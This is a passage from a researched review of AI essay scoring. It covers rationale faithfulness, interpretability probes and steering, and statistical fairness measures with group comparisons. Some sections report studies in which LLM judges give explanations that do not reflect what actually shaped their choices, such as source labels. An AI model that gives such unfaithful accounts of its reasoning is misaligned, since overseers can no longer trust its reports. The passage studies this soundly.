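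It is also hard to say whether 0.60 is high, because the second rater's reasons weren't available to show how similar two people's rationales would have been. Embeddings also capture topic better than they capture judgment. "Uses the articles accurately" and "uses the articles inaccurately" may get similar embeddings because they are about the same thing, although they support different scores.

None of this shows whether a grader's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect how it reached the score. If a grader writes its score first and its reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have produced the score. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the score, because an LLM generates each word from the text before it, but something else may have shaped both. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving LLMs worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer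 was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. The same year, Naismith and colleagues had GPT-4 rate writing and warned that its rationales might rationalise decisions based on biasing features.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this concern in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They had LLMs choose the better of two summaries, one by an LLM and one by an older program, and explain their choice. The judges saw the same texts with no source labels, correct labels, swapped labels, swapped labels followed by the correct ones, or an official-looking badge that meant nothing. Both labels and badges substantially affected the explanations. Sometimes the explanation shifted towards the label while the choice stayed the same, so the label influenced the explanation but not the choice.

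An exam board could run the same test on the bus essay by telling the grader that it came from the top class or the bottom one. If the grader's reasons change with the label, they are not a reliable account of what is in the essay. Unchanged reasons would show only that the label didn't affect them, and they might still leave out the effect of length on the grade.

As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues also had the judge write notes on each criterion, citing passages, before it gave any preference. It couldn't change the notes afterwards and had to score from them alone. This made both its choices and its explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels. It also makes the rationale easier to test, because researchers can edit a note and see whether the score changes. If they change "misreports the first article" to "reports the first article correctly" and the score stays at 3, the score didn't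 depend on that note.

A plausible rationale is weak evidence of how a grader reached its score, but it can still be a good argument for the score. If the rationale for a 3 points out that the essay gets the first article's meaning backwards, a teacher can check the article and confirm the mistake, which justifies the 3 however the grader reached it. But a rationale for one essay doesn't show that the grader will notice the same mistake in the next 10,000, which the state needs to know before trusting the grader to score them.

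### Regressing scores on text features

Another way to find out what a grader rewards is to measure properties of many essays, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and fit a regression that predicts the grader's scores from them. Fitting the same regression to human scores shows whether people weight the properties differently.

Corsi and colleagues correlated 33 text measures with marks. Many of the measures overlapped, so for their regression they combined them into six that kept about 80% of the variation, and they controlled for the university. They concluded that the models rewarded linguistic features more strongly than the human markers did. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports a tiny gap in the same direction for French certification essays. For both models and human raters, the correlations between scores and linguistic features differed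 from those of the reference scores by only about 0.01.

Random error weakens correlations, so noisier human marks alone could produce such a gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing slopes (how many marks each step up in vocabulary is worth), which random error in the marks doesn't bias. But a model that squeezes its marks into a narrow range, as Corsi and colleagues' models did, will have smaller slopes for every feature. Comparing proportions, such as how much vocabulary counts relative to use of evidence, would be more informative.

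To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of skill at argument, researchers have to measure use of evidence, which is much harder than counting different words. Without such a measure, a regression has the same weakness as a simple correlation, because it attributes to vocabulary the effect of any skill at argument that goes with it.

### Inside 25 language models

Researchers can also look inside an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. As the model processes an essay, each layer of the network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next.

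Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied the activations of 25 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The largest had about 10 billion parameters. The models scored 75 responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese English test for college students, on three tasks: short answers, opinion emails, and essays. The test's human raters use six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument.

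Huang and colleagues first used probes, which are simple regressions that predict the human score from a model's activations at one layer. They fitted each probe to all the responses but one, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for every response. At the best layer, the predictions explained on average 43% of the variance in human scores for the short answers, 63% for the emails and 77% for the essays. After a correction for picking the best layer, the predictions beat chance in only 9 of the 25 models for the short answers, but in 22 for the emails and all 25 for the essays.

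The models therefore contain information about the quality of the longer pieces, but they may not use it. The information usually faded towards the last layer, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, a probe on that layer did worse than guessing the average score.

The researchers next tested whether the model represents the grading criteria separately. An LLM rewrote 26 strong responses so that each version got worse on only one criterion, producing 104 damaged versions. Two trained raters, working separately, identified the damaged criterion every time. Subtracting the average activations for the damaged versions from those for the originals gives a "direction", a list of numbers that represents the difference between, say, good and bad grammar. The criteria had at least partly separate directions on the two longer tasks but not on the short answers, where the directions for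 grammar and spelling were indistinguishable.

In the last step, steering, the researchers added one of the directions to a model's activations while it scored a response, to test whether that direction affected the score. If the model judges grammar separately, then when it scores an essay with damaged grammar, adding the grammar direction should raise the score more than adding the vocabulary direction. Steering differs from the better-known technique of activation patching, which replaces some activations with corrupted ones and measures how the prediction changes (*A Circuit for Plural Reference*, 2026).

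Over 74,304 comparisons, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of the matching direction's effect. Among the four criteria that moved the score and had reliable measurements, none of the 10 possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect on scores in general. The direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect.

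Unreliable directions could hide a real difference, so Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the most reliable quarter of the directions. The advantage rose to about 8%, still small. Among the seven models that agreed best with human raters, the advantage was 1.9%. The researchers conclude that the rubric's criteria don't work as separate controls in these models, and that agreement with human scores is not evidence that they do.

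This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a rubric governs an LLM's score, but the design allows a more favourable reading. The models gave only one overall score, which better vocabulary ought to raise even if an essay's real problem is grammar, and a human rater might well let one make up for the other. A better test would ask for six separate marks and check whether the grammar direction moves the grammar mark most. Human raters show the halo effect too, and the 75 responses had only overall human scores, so Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had failed to separate the criteria or had copied the same failure from people.

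The models were also weak graders. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores, and no model reached 0.80. The study used the same grading prompt for every model, so it can't show what happens when examiners change the rubric. Schools use larger models trained to follow instructions, which may behave differently.

Some test makers design their scoring to limit the problem. In a 2026 report on the Duolingo English Test, quoted by Huang and colleagues, Madnani and colleagues write that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Duolingo divides writing into components and lets an LLM's rating affect only one component at a time. Anyone can therefore see how far the rating could have moved the total, even though exactly how the LLM arrived at it remains unknown.

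### What No More Marking's judges respond to

No More Marking, a British company that sells writing assessments to schools, has used AI judges for over a year. The judges see two pieces of writing and choose the better one. In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), the company's director of education, Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Wheadon, set out what they think the judges respond to. Two people make the same choice about 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82–83% of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon infer that the AI broadly values the same things in children's writing as people do.

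They add that AI scores rise as children get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research would predict. When they split schools between AI and human judges, the correlation between children's results from one session to the next was about the same for both.

Despite the article's title, all of this evidence is about scores, and none of it comes from examining the model's inner workings. Older children write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably do so in the next. A judge that just chose the longer piece could therefore produce similar patterns over time, and might agree with people fairly often too. Christodoulou and Wheadon give length as an example of something an AI could measure reliably and meaninglessly, but they report no test that rules out length as the basis for the AI's judgments.

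Their closest evidence to response-process evidence comes from Christodoulou, who reviews the best pieces, the weakest pieces and the largest disagreements between AI and people after each assessment. Most of the large disagreements turn out to be human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Christodoulou has also tried to think of a way to trick the judges but hasn't found one that would work.

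The article gives no counts, and a review of disagreements can't find faults that the AI shares with people. An experienced reader's impressions are still useful, and the company's interest in selling the product doesn't make them wrong. The company lists deliberate attempts to fool the judges, unusual responses, comparisons with reading and mathematics tests, and effects on teaching as future work. For now it recommends that people make 10% of the judgments, which is enough for a person to see every piece twice.

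### Can an opaque grader be valid?

Bennett and Zhang advised testing programmes to keep trained people in the process unless a broad base of evidence justified using the machine alone. Their main reason, as Williamson quotes it, was that "human raters can understand what they read. Computers, at least as yet, cannot." They wrote this before modern LLMs existed. Whether LLMs understand text is now a philosophical dispute that an exam board can't settle.

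Understanding matters in marking because rubrics don't cover every answer. If a pupil writes an essay about buses as a letter from a driver, the rubric gives no guidance, but a marker who understands the letter can still tell whether it responds to the opposing argument. An exam board can test an AI grader for this ability without settling whether it understands English. The board can have experts and the grader score several hundred unusual answers like this and compare the results. A grader that does well has at least the ability the board needs, while one that does badly needs a person to mark alongside it, even if its defenders can show that it understands English.

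Bennett and Zhang acknowledged that human marking is not fully understood either. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that neural networks are not substantially more opaque than people, and that critics hold the networks to an unrealistically high standard. The evidence on think-aloud studies supports this argument up to a point, since a teacher's rationale, like an LLM's, may be a rationalisation.

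The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replied in 2021 that this compares the wrong things, because courts have procedures designed to correct for individual judges' biases rather than relying on one judge's private reasoning. Williamson points out that exam boards likewise train, standardise and monitor their markers. Adams added in 2023 that people know the social norms behind one another's decisions, which makes those decisions easier to understand even when nobody explains them.

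These replies are stronger on accountability than on validity. Monitoring mostly means checking marks, and a board can check a machine's marks in the same way as a teacher's. But a successful check is weaker evidence that an LLM will mark later essays well. If a history teacher marks 20 practice essays correctly, the board can reasonably expect sensible marks on the 21st, because teachers share a language and education and tend to fail in familiar ways. An LLM may fail on an essay that looks ordinary to people, so the board needs to test it on more practice essays, including stranger ones, before it can reasonably expect the same.

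Opacity also makes a score harder to challenge, an objection that Tes, the British education magazine, has raised about high-stakes exams. However, a pupil who appeals mostly needs to know whether the mark was deserved. A senior examiner can re-mark the essay and give reasons without knowing how the first marker, human or machine, reached its mark. Re-marking on appeal does not help pupils whose marks were wrong but who had no reason to suspect an error.

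Whether an opaque grader can be valid depends partly on how validity is defined. On Borsboom's view, a grader could be valid without anyone knowing it. Under the *Standards*, other evidence has to make up for the lack of expert inspection, which makes the case for validity harder to build but not impossible. *AI and exam marking*, from the English exam board AQA, treats unexplained scores as one barrier alongside unreliability and bias.

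A partial explanation of a model's scores may not be enough. Williamson suggests measuring Ferrara and Qunbar's "significant portion" of explainable features as a share of the variance in scores. Suppose explainable features account for 90% of the variance, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The unexplained part still has a standard deviation of √0.10, or about 0.32 points. This would do little harm if it were spread randomly across pupils, but it could be a serious fault if it were concentrated on those who write in an unusual way, and the 90% figure would be the same in either case.

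Examiners may not have to give up transparency to get accuracy. Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that opaque systems are usually more accurate, and Williamson notes that they don't always mark better than other graders. A board choosing between an opaque and a transparent grader should first compare their accuracy on its own essays. If the transparent grader does as well, the opaque one would require extra evidence without improving accuracy.

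## Statistical definitions of fair scoring

Under the *Standards*, a score should mean the same thing for every test taker. Researchers can't measure this directly, but they can compare an AI grader's scores with human scores in each group of pupils. They can do this in several ways, and a grader can appear fair by one measure and unfair by another. In the formulas, M, H and T again stand for the machine's score, a human rating and the human true score, and G is the pupil's group, such as pupils who learned English as a second language.

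### Errors within each group

The usual fairness check is the standardized mean difference (SMD), calculated separately for each group. It is the group's average machine score minus its average human score, in standard deviations. The 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer sets a limit of 0.10 in either direction for each group (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023, *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*). For all test takers together, the limit is 0.15 (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*). The framework also suggests other group checks, such as whether machine scores predict an outside measure equally well for each group, but it sets no numerical limits for them. A competition to score answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American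 survey of pupils' achievement, required only the SMD as a fairness check.

Examiners can still use judgment when applying the limit. In one of the ETS guide's fictitious case studies, they accept an SMD of 0.12 on one question because the group is small and a review finds nothing wrong with the question. They reject another question with an SMD of 0.145, where the group is large, the wording looks troublesome and the grader performs poorly in general.

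Researchers also compare agreement between machine and rater across groups. This comparison can mislead because quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends on how spread out a group's scores are. If the average squared difference between machine and rater scores is 0.50 in two groups, the grader is equally accurate in both. But if machine and rater scores each have a variance of 1.25 in the first group and 0.75 in the second, and their averages match within each group, QWK is 1 − 0.50/2.50 = 0.80 in the first and 1 − 0.50/1.50 = 0.67 in the second.

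Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, proposed three measures, each based on a regression:

- Overall score accuracy: (M − H)² = a + b_G + error
- Overall score difference: M − H = a + b_G + error
- Conditional score difference: M − H = a + cH + b_G + error

Here b_G is a separate constant for each group. Each measure is the share of variance that these constants explain. For the conditional difference, it is the share they explain beyond what the human score already explains in the regression.

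The measures were tried on artificial graders, using real human scores from a test of spoken English. The test takers came from six native-language groups, and raters scored their responses from 1 to 4. "None" in the table means that native language had no statistically significant effect.

| What the artificial grader used | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
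| Random numbers | 2.0% | 18.9% | None |
| Human score plus a small random error | None | 1.2% | None |
| Human score plus a larger random error | 0.3% | 5.8% | None |
| Home country and country of the test | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The country-based grader ignored what people said but had almost no overall difference, because it gave each group roughly that group's average score. The random grader had no conditional difference, because its scores were equally bad for everyone. A fairness measure is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the scores are valid.

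The grader with the larger random error had no information about native language either, but it failed the SMD check, with −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers. Its scores came from a regression, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, and German speakers lost the most because their human average was high, at 3.35. When Loukina and colleagues drew a sample in which every group had the same spread of human scores, this grader's SMDs all fell below 0.02. The grader therefore needed to be more accurate at the ends of the scale, and looking for something peculiar in German speakers' English would not have helped. German speakers would still have lost marks, though, since their average fell to 3.16 under this grader.

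### Comparing people of equal skill

Test makers have long had a method for multiple-choice questions that allows for real differences in skill between groups. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability, θ, have different chances of answering it correctly. Without DIF:

P(correct | θ, G) = P(correct | θ)

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure uses the total test score in place of θ. Among pupils with a total score of 30, for example, 60% of first-language speakers and 50% of second-language speakers might answer a question correctly. Their odds of a correct answer are then 1.5 and 1.0, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The procedure combines the ratios from every level of total score, and experts review the question if the combined ratio is far from 1.

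DIF is awkward for the bus essay. An exam with one essay has no total score to match pupils on. And if the task is harder for pupils from villages without buses, the essay can show DIF even when the grader is perfect. To isolate the grader, Johnson and McCaffrey compare pupils whose essays have the same human true score. They take three candidate definitions of fairness from machine learning:

- Independence: P(M | G) = P(M). The machine's scores have the same distribution in every group.
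- Separation: P(M | T, G) = P(M | T). Among pupils with equal true scores, the machine's score doesn't depend on group.
- Sufficiency: P(T | M, G) = P(T | M). Among pupils with equal machine scores, the true score doesn't depend on group.

They reject independence as too strict for tests, because if one group writes better, equal score distributions would be unfair to it. They consider the other two reasonable, and note that DIF analysis uses the same principle as separation.

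However, separation can fail for a harmless reason. The true score describes a single essay, and a strong writer can write a weak essay on a particular topic. If the machine detects signs of lasting skill that the raters' scores for that essay don't reflect, the more skilled group will get higher machine scores at the same true score. Johnson and McCaffrey would still call the grader fair for the test as a whole, provided that group membership affects the score only through its link with skill.

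### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

Take two groups of pupils whose true scores average 4.0 and 3.5. The machine's score is the true score plus a random error that averages zero and doesn't depend on group, so separation holds. Within each group, 80% of the variance in machine scores comes from true scores, a reliability of 0.8. Assuming normal distributions, the expected true score of a pupil with machine score M is:

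E(T | M, g) = 0.8 × M + 0.2 × (group g's average true score)

For a pupil with a machine score of 4, this gives 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0 in the higher-scoring group and 3.2 + 0.7 = 3.9 in the other. The gap is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so sufficiency fails even though the grader treats both groups the same way. This happens because a 4 is further above average in the lower-scoring group, so it is more likely to include some good luck.

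The state could repair sufficiency by reporting the expected true score from the formula. But then two pupils whose essays both deserve a 4 would get different scores on average, 4.0 and 3.9, purely because of their groups. Separation would fail by the same 0.10. In this example, both definitions can hold only if the groups have the same average or the grader makes no errors. Greater accuracy narrows the gap, to 0.025 at a reliability of 0.95.

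Separation seems to me the better requirement for marking. A mark is supposed to reflect the work, and no exam board could defend taking a tenth of a point off an essay because of who else is in the writer's group. Sufficiency matters more to someone using the scores to predict. If a college admitted everyone with a 4, its students from the second group would write slightly worse on average, but it could ask for a second essay, which reduces the error for everyone.

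The usual SMD check doesn't test separation. In the example, the average machine score equals the average human score in both groups, so both SMDs are zero, before the repair and after it. Before the repair separation holds, and after it separation fails. A grader fitted by least squares can have the opposite problem. If it satisfies separation and its scores correlate with true scores at r, Johnson and McCaffrey's algebra gives:

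mean of M − mean of H in group g = (r² − 1) × (group g's average − overall average)

With r² = 0.8, a group half a point above the overall average gets machine scores 0.10 too low. If the standard deviation is 1, a grader that satisfies separation is then right at the limit. Johnson and McCaffrey conclude that the SMD is a suitable check on sufficiency when the machine's score is the best available prediction of the true score, but not a valid test of separation. Debelak and Ziegler's protocol has the same limitation because it requires an average error near zero in each group.

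*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) applies a measure called equalised odds, which requires two rates to be the same in every group: the share of deserving pupils who get a high score, and the share of undeserving pupils who do. This is separation applied to a yes-or-no decision. A grader that satisfies separation on the full scale can still fail equalised odds once there is a pass mark. If the pass mark in the example is 4.0 and the machine scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the grader fails 15% of deserving pupils in the higher-scoring group and 19% in the lower-scoring group, because more of the deserving pupils in the lower-scoring group are only just above the pass mark. This difference harms pupils in the lower-scoring group, but looking for prejudice in the grader won't fix it.

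Loukina and colleagues met the same kind of conflict when they built real graders for the speaking test:

| Grader | Correlation with human scores | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate grader for each native language | 0.72 | None | 13.5% |
| Only the 34 features least related to native language | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

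A developer trying only to eliminate the overall difference would have chosen the separate graders, which factor native language into every score. Loukina and colleagues think overall accuracy might matter most where countries use a system independently and never compare scores. But they consider failing on the conditional difference unacceptable in a high-stakes international test.

### When human scores are noisy

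Separation compares pupils with the same true score, which nobody observes. Matching pupils on a single human rating instead can produce a false difference between groups.

Consider a perfect grader, with M = T, and two groups whose averages differ by 0.5. The human ratings have a within-group reliability of 0.6. A regression of M on H and group estimates the group difference as:

(difference in average M) − slope × (difference in average H)

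Noise in the ratings reduces the slope from 1 to 0.6, so the perfect grader appears to favour the higher-scoring group by 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.20 points. If a grader deducted 0.20 points from everyone in that group, the estimate would be 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, and the bias would go undetected.

This may explain an odd result from Loukina and colleagues' 77-feature grader. Relative to their human scores, German speakers' machine scores were 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers', but they were 0.16 points higher when the regression held the human score constant. Loukina and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that the grader might be overscoring German speakers. But two raters correlated at only 0.66, and German speakers' human scores averaged 0.43 points higher than Spanish speakers'. The published figures imply a within-group reliability of roughly 0.58, and a rise of about 0.76 in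 the machine's score for each point of true score. A grader that satisfied separation would then show an overall difference of (0.76 − 1) × 0.43 = −0.10 and a conditional difference of 0.76 × (1 − 0.58) × 0.43 = 0.14. Both are close to the published differences, which therefore show little sign of bias in either direction. Loukina and colleagues' artificial graders couldn't have exposed the problem, because they treated the observed human score as the truth.

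The simplest remedy is errors-in-variables regression, which corrects the slope for the unreliability of the ratings. In the example of the perfect grader, it divides the slope of 0.6 by the reliability of 0.6 to get a corrected slope of 1, and the false difference disappears. Estimating the reliability requires a sample of responses with two ratings each, and an error in that estimate makes the correction inaccurate. If the examiners estimate the reliability as 0.7 instead of 0.6, the corrected slope is 0.86 and a false difference of 0.07 remains.

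Johnson and McCaffrey also propose a structural equation model, which treats the true score as an unobserved variable:

M = a_g + b_g × T + error

Separation requires the intercept a_g, the slope b_g and the error variance to be the same in every group, and a single test covers all three. The test assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful on a scale with three or four points. On one of three reading questions, this model showed a violation and the errors-in-variables regression didn't. The largest gap between groups on that question was about 0.06 points on a three-point scale, so the result, though statistically significant with about 18,500 answers, meant little in practice. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) describes a third method, which combines the human and machine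 scores into a statistic that stands in for the true score. Nobody had compared it with the other two when the 2023 chapter appeared.

### When human scores are biased

These corrections remove only random error, so any bias that the raters share stays in the true score. If the raters all mark unusual phrasing too harshly, an AI grader that copies the penalty satisfies separation, while one that judges the phrasing fairly seems to favour the pupils who use it.

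When a scoring centre assigns essays to raters at random, ratings can depend on group only through the true score, because the true score is defined by those raters. The assumption that human ratings are fair in this statistical sense then holds automatically, whether or not the raters are prejudiced.

Johnson and McCaffrey propose checking the raters first. Scoring centres mix in essays that several experts have already scored, and retrain or remove raters who deviate from the experts. A few biased raters do little damage if the rest are sound, because essays are assigned at random and the bias acts like random noise. But this method assumes that the experts are unbiased, and they may dislike the same phrasing that biased raters do. An outside measure, such as a later history essay, gives a partly independent check, unless the history teachers share the prejudice.

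A grader can be unfair even when it is trained on fair ratings. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) describes bias that enters in training when a feature relates to the human scores differently in different groups. For example, longer essays might contain fuller arguments in one group and more repetition in another. A grader that learns a single weight for length will then score the second group's long essays too high, even if the raters judged every essay correctly.

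Some researchers look for such features with differential feature functioning, which checks whether a feature's average differs between groups among pupils with the same score:

E(X | M, G) = E(X | M)

Some versions use H in place of M. Johnson and McCaffrey show that the check can flag the wrong feature. If a grader uses two features and only one is inflated for a group, the machine's score is inflated too, so the other feature looks too low by comparison. If both are inflated by the same amount, the check flags neither.

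Prompted graders may not have been trained on scores from a state's own raters, but examiners still judge their fairness against those raters' scores. These graders also have biases from other sources. Casabianca and colleagues point out that the text used to train language models typically doesn't represent the cultural diversity of the people taking a test, and that developers' attempts to remove bias vary in effectiveness.

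### Small and overlapping groups

A fairness check is least dependable for the groups with the fewest pupils. If the differences between machine and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, in units of the human standard deviation, the 0.10 limit works like this:

| Pupils in the group | Standard error of the SMD | Chance that a grader with no bias fails | Chance that a grader with a real SMD of 0.20 passes |
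|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.12 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 10% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

McCaffrey and colleagues warn that results for small groups may be unreliable and advise programmes to record in advance which groups they will check and the minimum sample size. This prevents false alarms but leaves the smallest groups unchecked. Accepting a larger SMD because a group is small, as in their case study, is also hard to justify to the pupils in that group, because each of them loses as much as they would in a large one.

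Combining characteristics makes groups even smaller, but checking each characteristic only on its own can hide a bias completely. For example, with four groups of equal size, a grader might score girls who learned English late 0.2 too low and boys who learned it late 0.2 too high, and do the reverse for native speakers. Every pupil would get the wrong score, but the average error would be zero for girls, boys, late learners and native speakers. The bias would be visible only in the averages for the four combined groups.

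Checking more combinations of student characteristics makes a false alarm more likely. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and two income levels make 28 combinations. If each check has a 5% chance of flagging a fair grader and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%.

An obvious remedy is to collect more essays from small groups, or to pool several years of results. Where that isn't possible, statisticians can borrow information from the other groups. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test of this kind, designed to hold up in small samples. In its simplest form, an empirical Bayes estimate is a weighted average:

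estimate = w × (the group's own SMD) + (1 − w) × (average SMD across groups)

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is how much the true SMDs vary between groups, estimated from all the groups together, and SE is the group's standard error. With τ = 0.05 and an average of zero, an observed SMD of −0.30 becomes −0.04 in a group of 25 and −0.22 in a group of 400. This adjustment is sensible if the small group is much like the others, but that is the assumption the examiners want to test. If the grader does score the small group 0.30 too low, perhaps because the group's members write in a dialect that hardly appears in the training essays, the adjusted SMD will usually be too small to flag the problem.

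When a check finds a real difference, a developer can retrain the grader with a penalty for group gaps, minimising the total squared error plus a multiple of the gaps' size. Johnson and McCaffrey tried this on a reading question. A strong penalty removed most of the unfairness and lowered the PRMSE only from 0.62 to about 0.60, though they thought it might be better not to use such an inaccurate grader at all. The penalty changes the weights of features without regard to what they measure, so it can reduce the weight of a relevant one. It also covers only the groups the developer names, and Johnson and McCaffrey warn that removing a gap between language groups could open one between girls and boys.

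## What group comparisons of AI graders have found

To apply these fairness measures, researchers need real test takers' work, human scores for it and a record of who wrote it. They need the human scores because a gap between groups' average scores isn't in itself evidence of bias (NCME, *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores*, 2025).

### E-rater and essays from mainland China

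Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater with human raters by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups the average human and e-rater scores were almost identical, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. In a 2014 summary, Bridgeman and colleagues called this especially puzzling because essays from Taiwan, where people speak the same language, showed no such difference.

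Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans*, looked for the cause of these differences in GRE essays from 2009 and 2010. These are some of their results for the task in which candidates discuss an issue. A positive SMD means e-rater scored higher.

| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
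| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

The Chinese essays were longer than average and contained more language errors, but they scored higher on e-rater's features for organisation and vocabulary. Five expert raters rescored 403 of the essays on which e-rater and people had disagreed most. Ramineni and colleagues concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content.

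They also noticed that people seemed to score by conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might give no more than a 3 to an essay whose errors obscure its meaning, however long it is, but in e-rater's formula, length and vocabulary can make up for the errors. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, add that the structure of the rating scale strongly influenced the raters, so some of the discrepancy may come from human scoring.

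Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that some candidates in mainland China had memorised passages of general, grammatical text, which human raters recognise as off topic but e-rater doesn't. The smaller gap on the GRE's other task supports this explanation, because candidates there criticise a given argument and memorised text is harder to fit in. The contrast with Taiwan also supports it, because it suggests that the gap comes from how candidates prepared rather than their first language. A review of the worst disagreements can't confirm the explanation, though, because those essays may not be typical of the 4,005.

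On the argument task, e-rater also gave some groups lower scores than human raters did, including test takers in Taiwan and African Americans. African American men and women averaged 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater. These differences had little effect on reported scores because ETS used e-rater on the GRE only to check a human rating and never averaged the two.

### Two graders on American school essays

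Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, studied a prompted grader given no marked examples. The Hechinger Report published figures from their June 2024 draft. GPT-4o scored 13,121 argumentative essays by American pupils on the six-point rubric that expert raters had used, without information about the pupils' ethnicity.

GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the human raters. Its average was about 0.9 points below the raters' for white, Black and Hispanic pupils, and about 1.1 points below for Asian Americans (3.2 against 4.3). Johnson and Zhang wrote that the extra penalty for Asian Americans didn't seem fair, and they couldn't explain it.

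GPT-4o's narrow range of scores may account for part of the penalty. The raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave three essays a 6. Asian Americans averaged 0.6 points above the overall average in the raters' scores and 0.4 points above it in GPT-4o's. A grader that shrank every difference by a third, regardless of who wrote the essay, would produce the same result.

The narrower range of scores should also have lowered weaker groups' scores by less than 0.9 points, but Black and Hispanic pupils lost about as much as white pupils. In another set of essays from the same collection, white pupils averaged about half a point more than Black pupils. If the gap was the same here, narrowing the range by a third would have lowered white pupils' scores by about 0.17 points more than Black pupils'. The published figures are too rounded to work out how much of the penalty the narrow range doesn't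 explain.

That other set comes from Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*. They fine-tuned a small language model, DeBERTa, on 10,875 essays and tested it on about 2,000 more:

| Group | Share of training essays | Test essays | QWK | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.2% | 98 | 0.81 | +0.16 |
| Black | 17.2% | 366 | 0.81 | +0.15 |
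| Hispanic | 27.6% | 537 | 0.81 | +0.17 |
| White | 46.6% | 894 | 0.84 | +0.15 |
| Other | 4.5% | 106 | 0.81 | +0.18 |

The standardised mean difference (SMD) exceeded the usual limit of 0.10 for every group, but the grader's scores were too high by almost the same amount in each, so a programme could correct them by subtracting a constant from every score. The SMDs differed from one another by less than the standard error for the Asian group, which is roughly 0.06.

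White pupils have the highest QWK. Badola and colleagues think the grader favours them because they wrote nearly half of the training essays. But QWK is the same for Hispanic pupils, who wrote 28% of the essays, as for Asian pupils, who wrote 4%, so a group's share of the training data can't explain much of the difference in QWK between groups.

Either fine-tuning or the change in essay questions could explain why the penalty on Asian Americans disappeared, because the two studies appear to have used separate halves of the collection, with different questions. Fine-tuning teaches a grader how local raters use the scale, which should help with the narrow range. Separating the two effects would require running both graders on the same essays.

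### Eleven first languages on the TOEFL

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays on two topics. The test set was 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007 on eight other topics, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages.

The public collection gives the ETS raters' scores only as bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gemma's scores fell in the right band for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.70, and accuracy barely varied between topics.

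Gayed then compared Gemma's average scores for different languages within each band. Essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese in all three. The table gives each language's average offset, in standard deviations of Gemma's scores within a band, alongside the share of its essays that ETS rated high:

| First language | Rated high by ETS | Offset |
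|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
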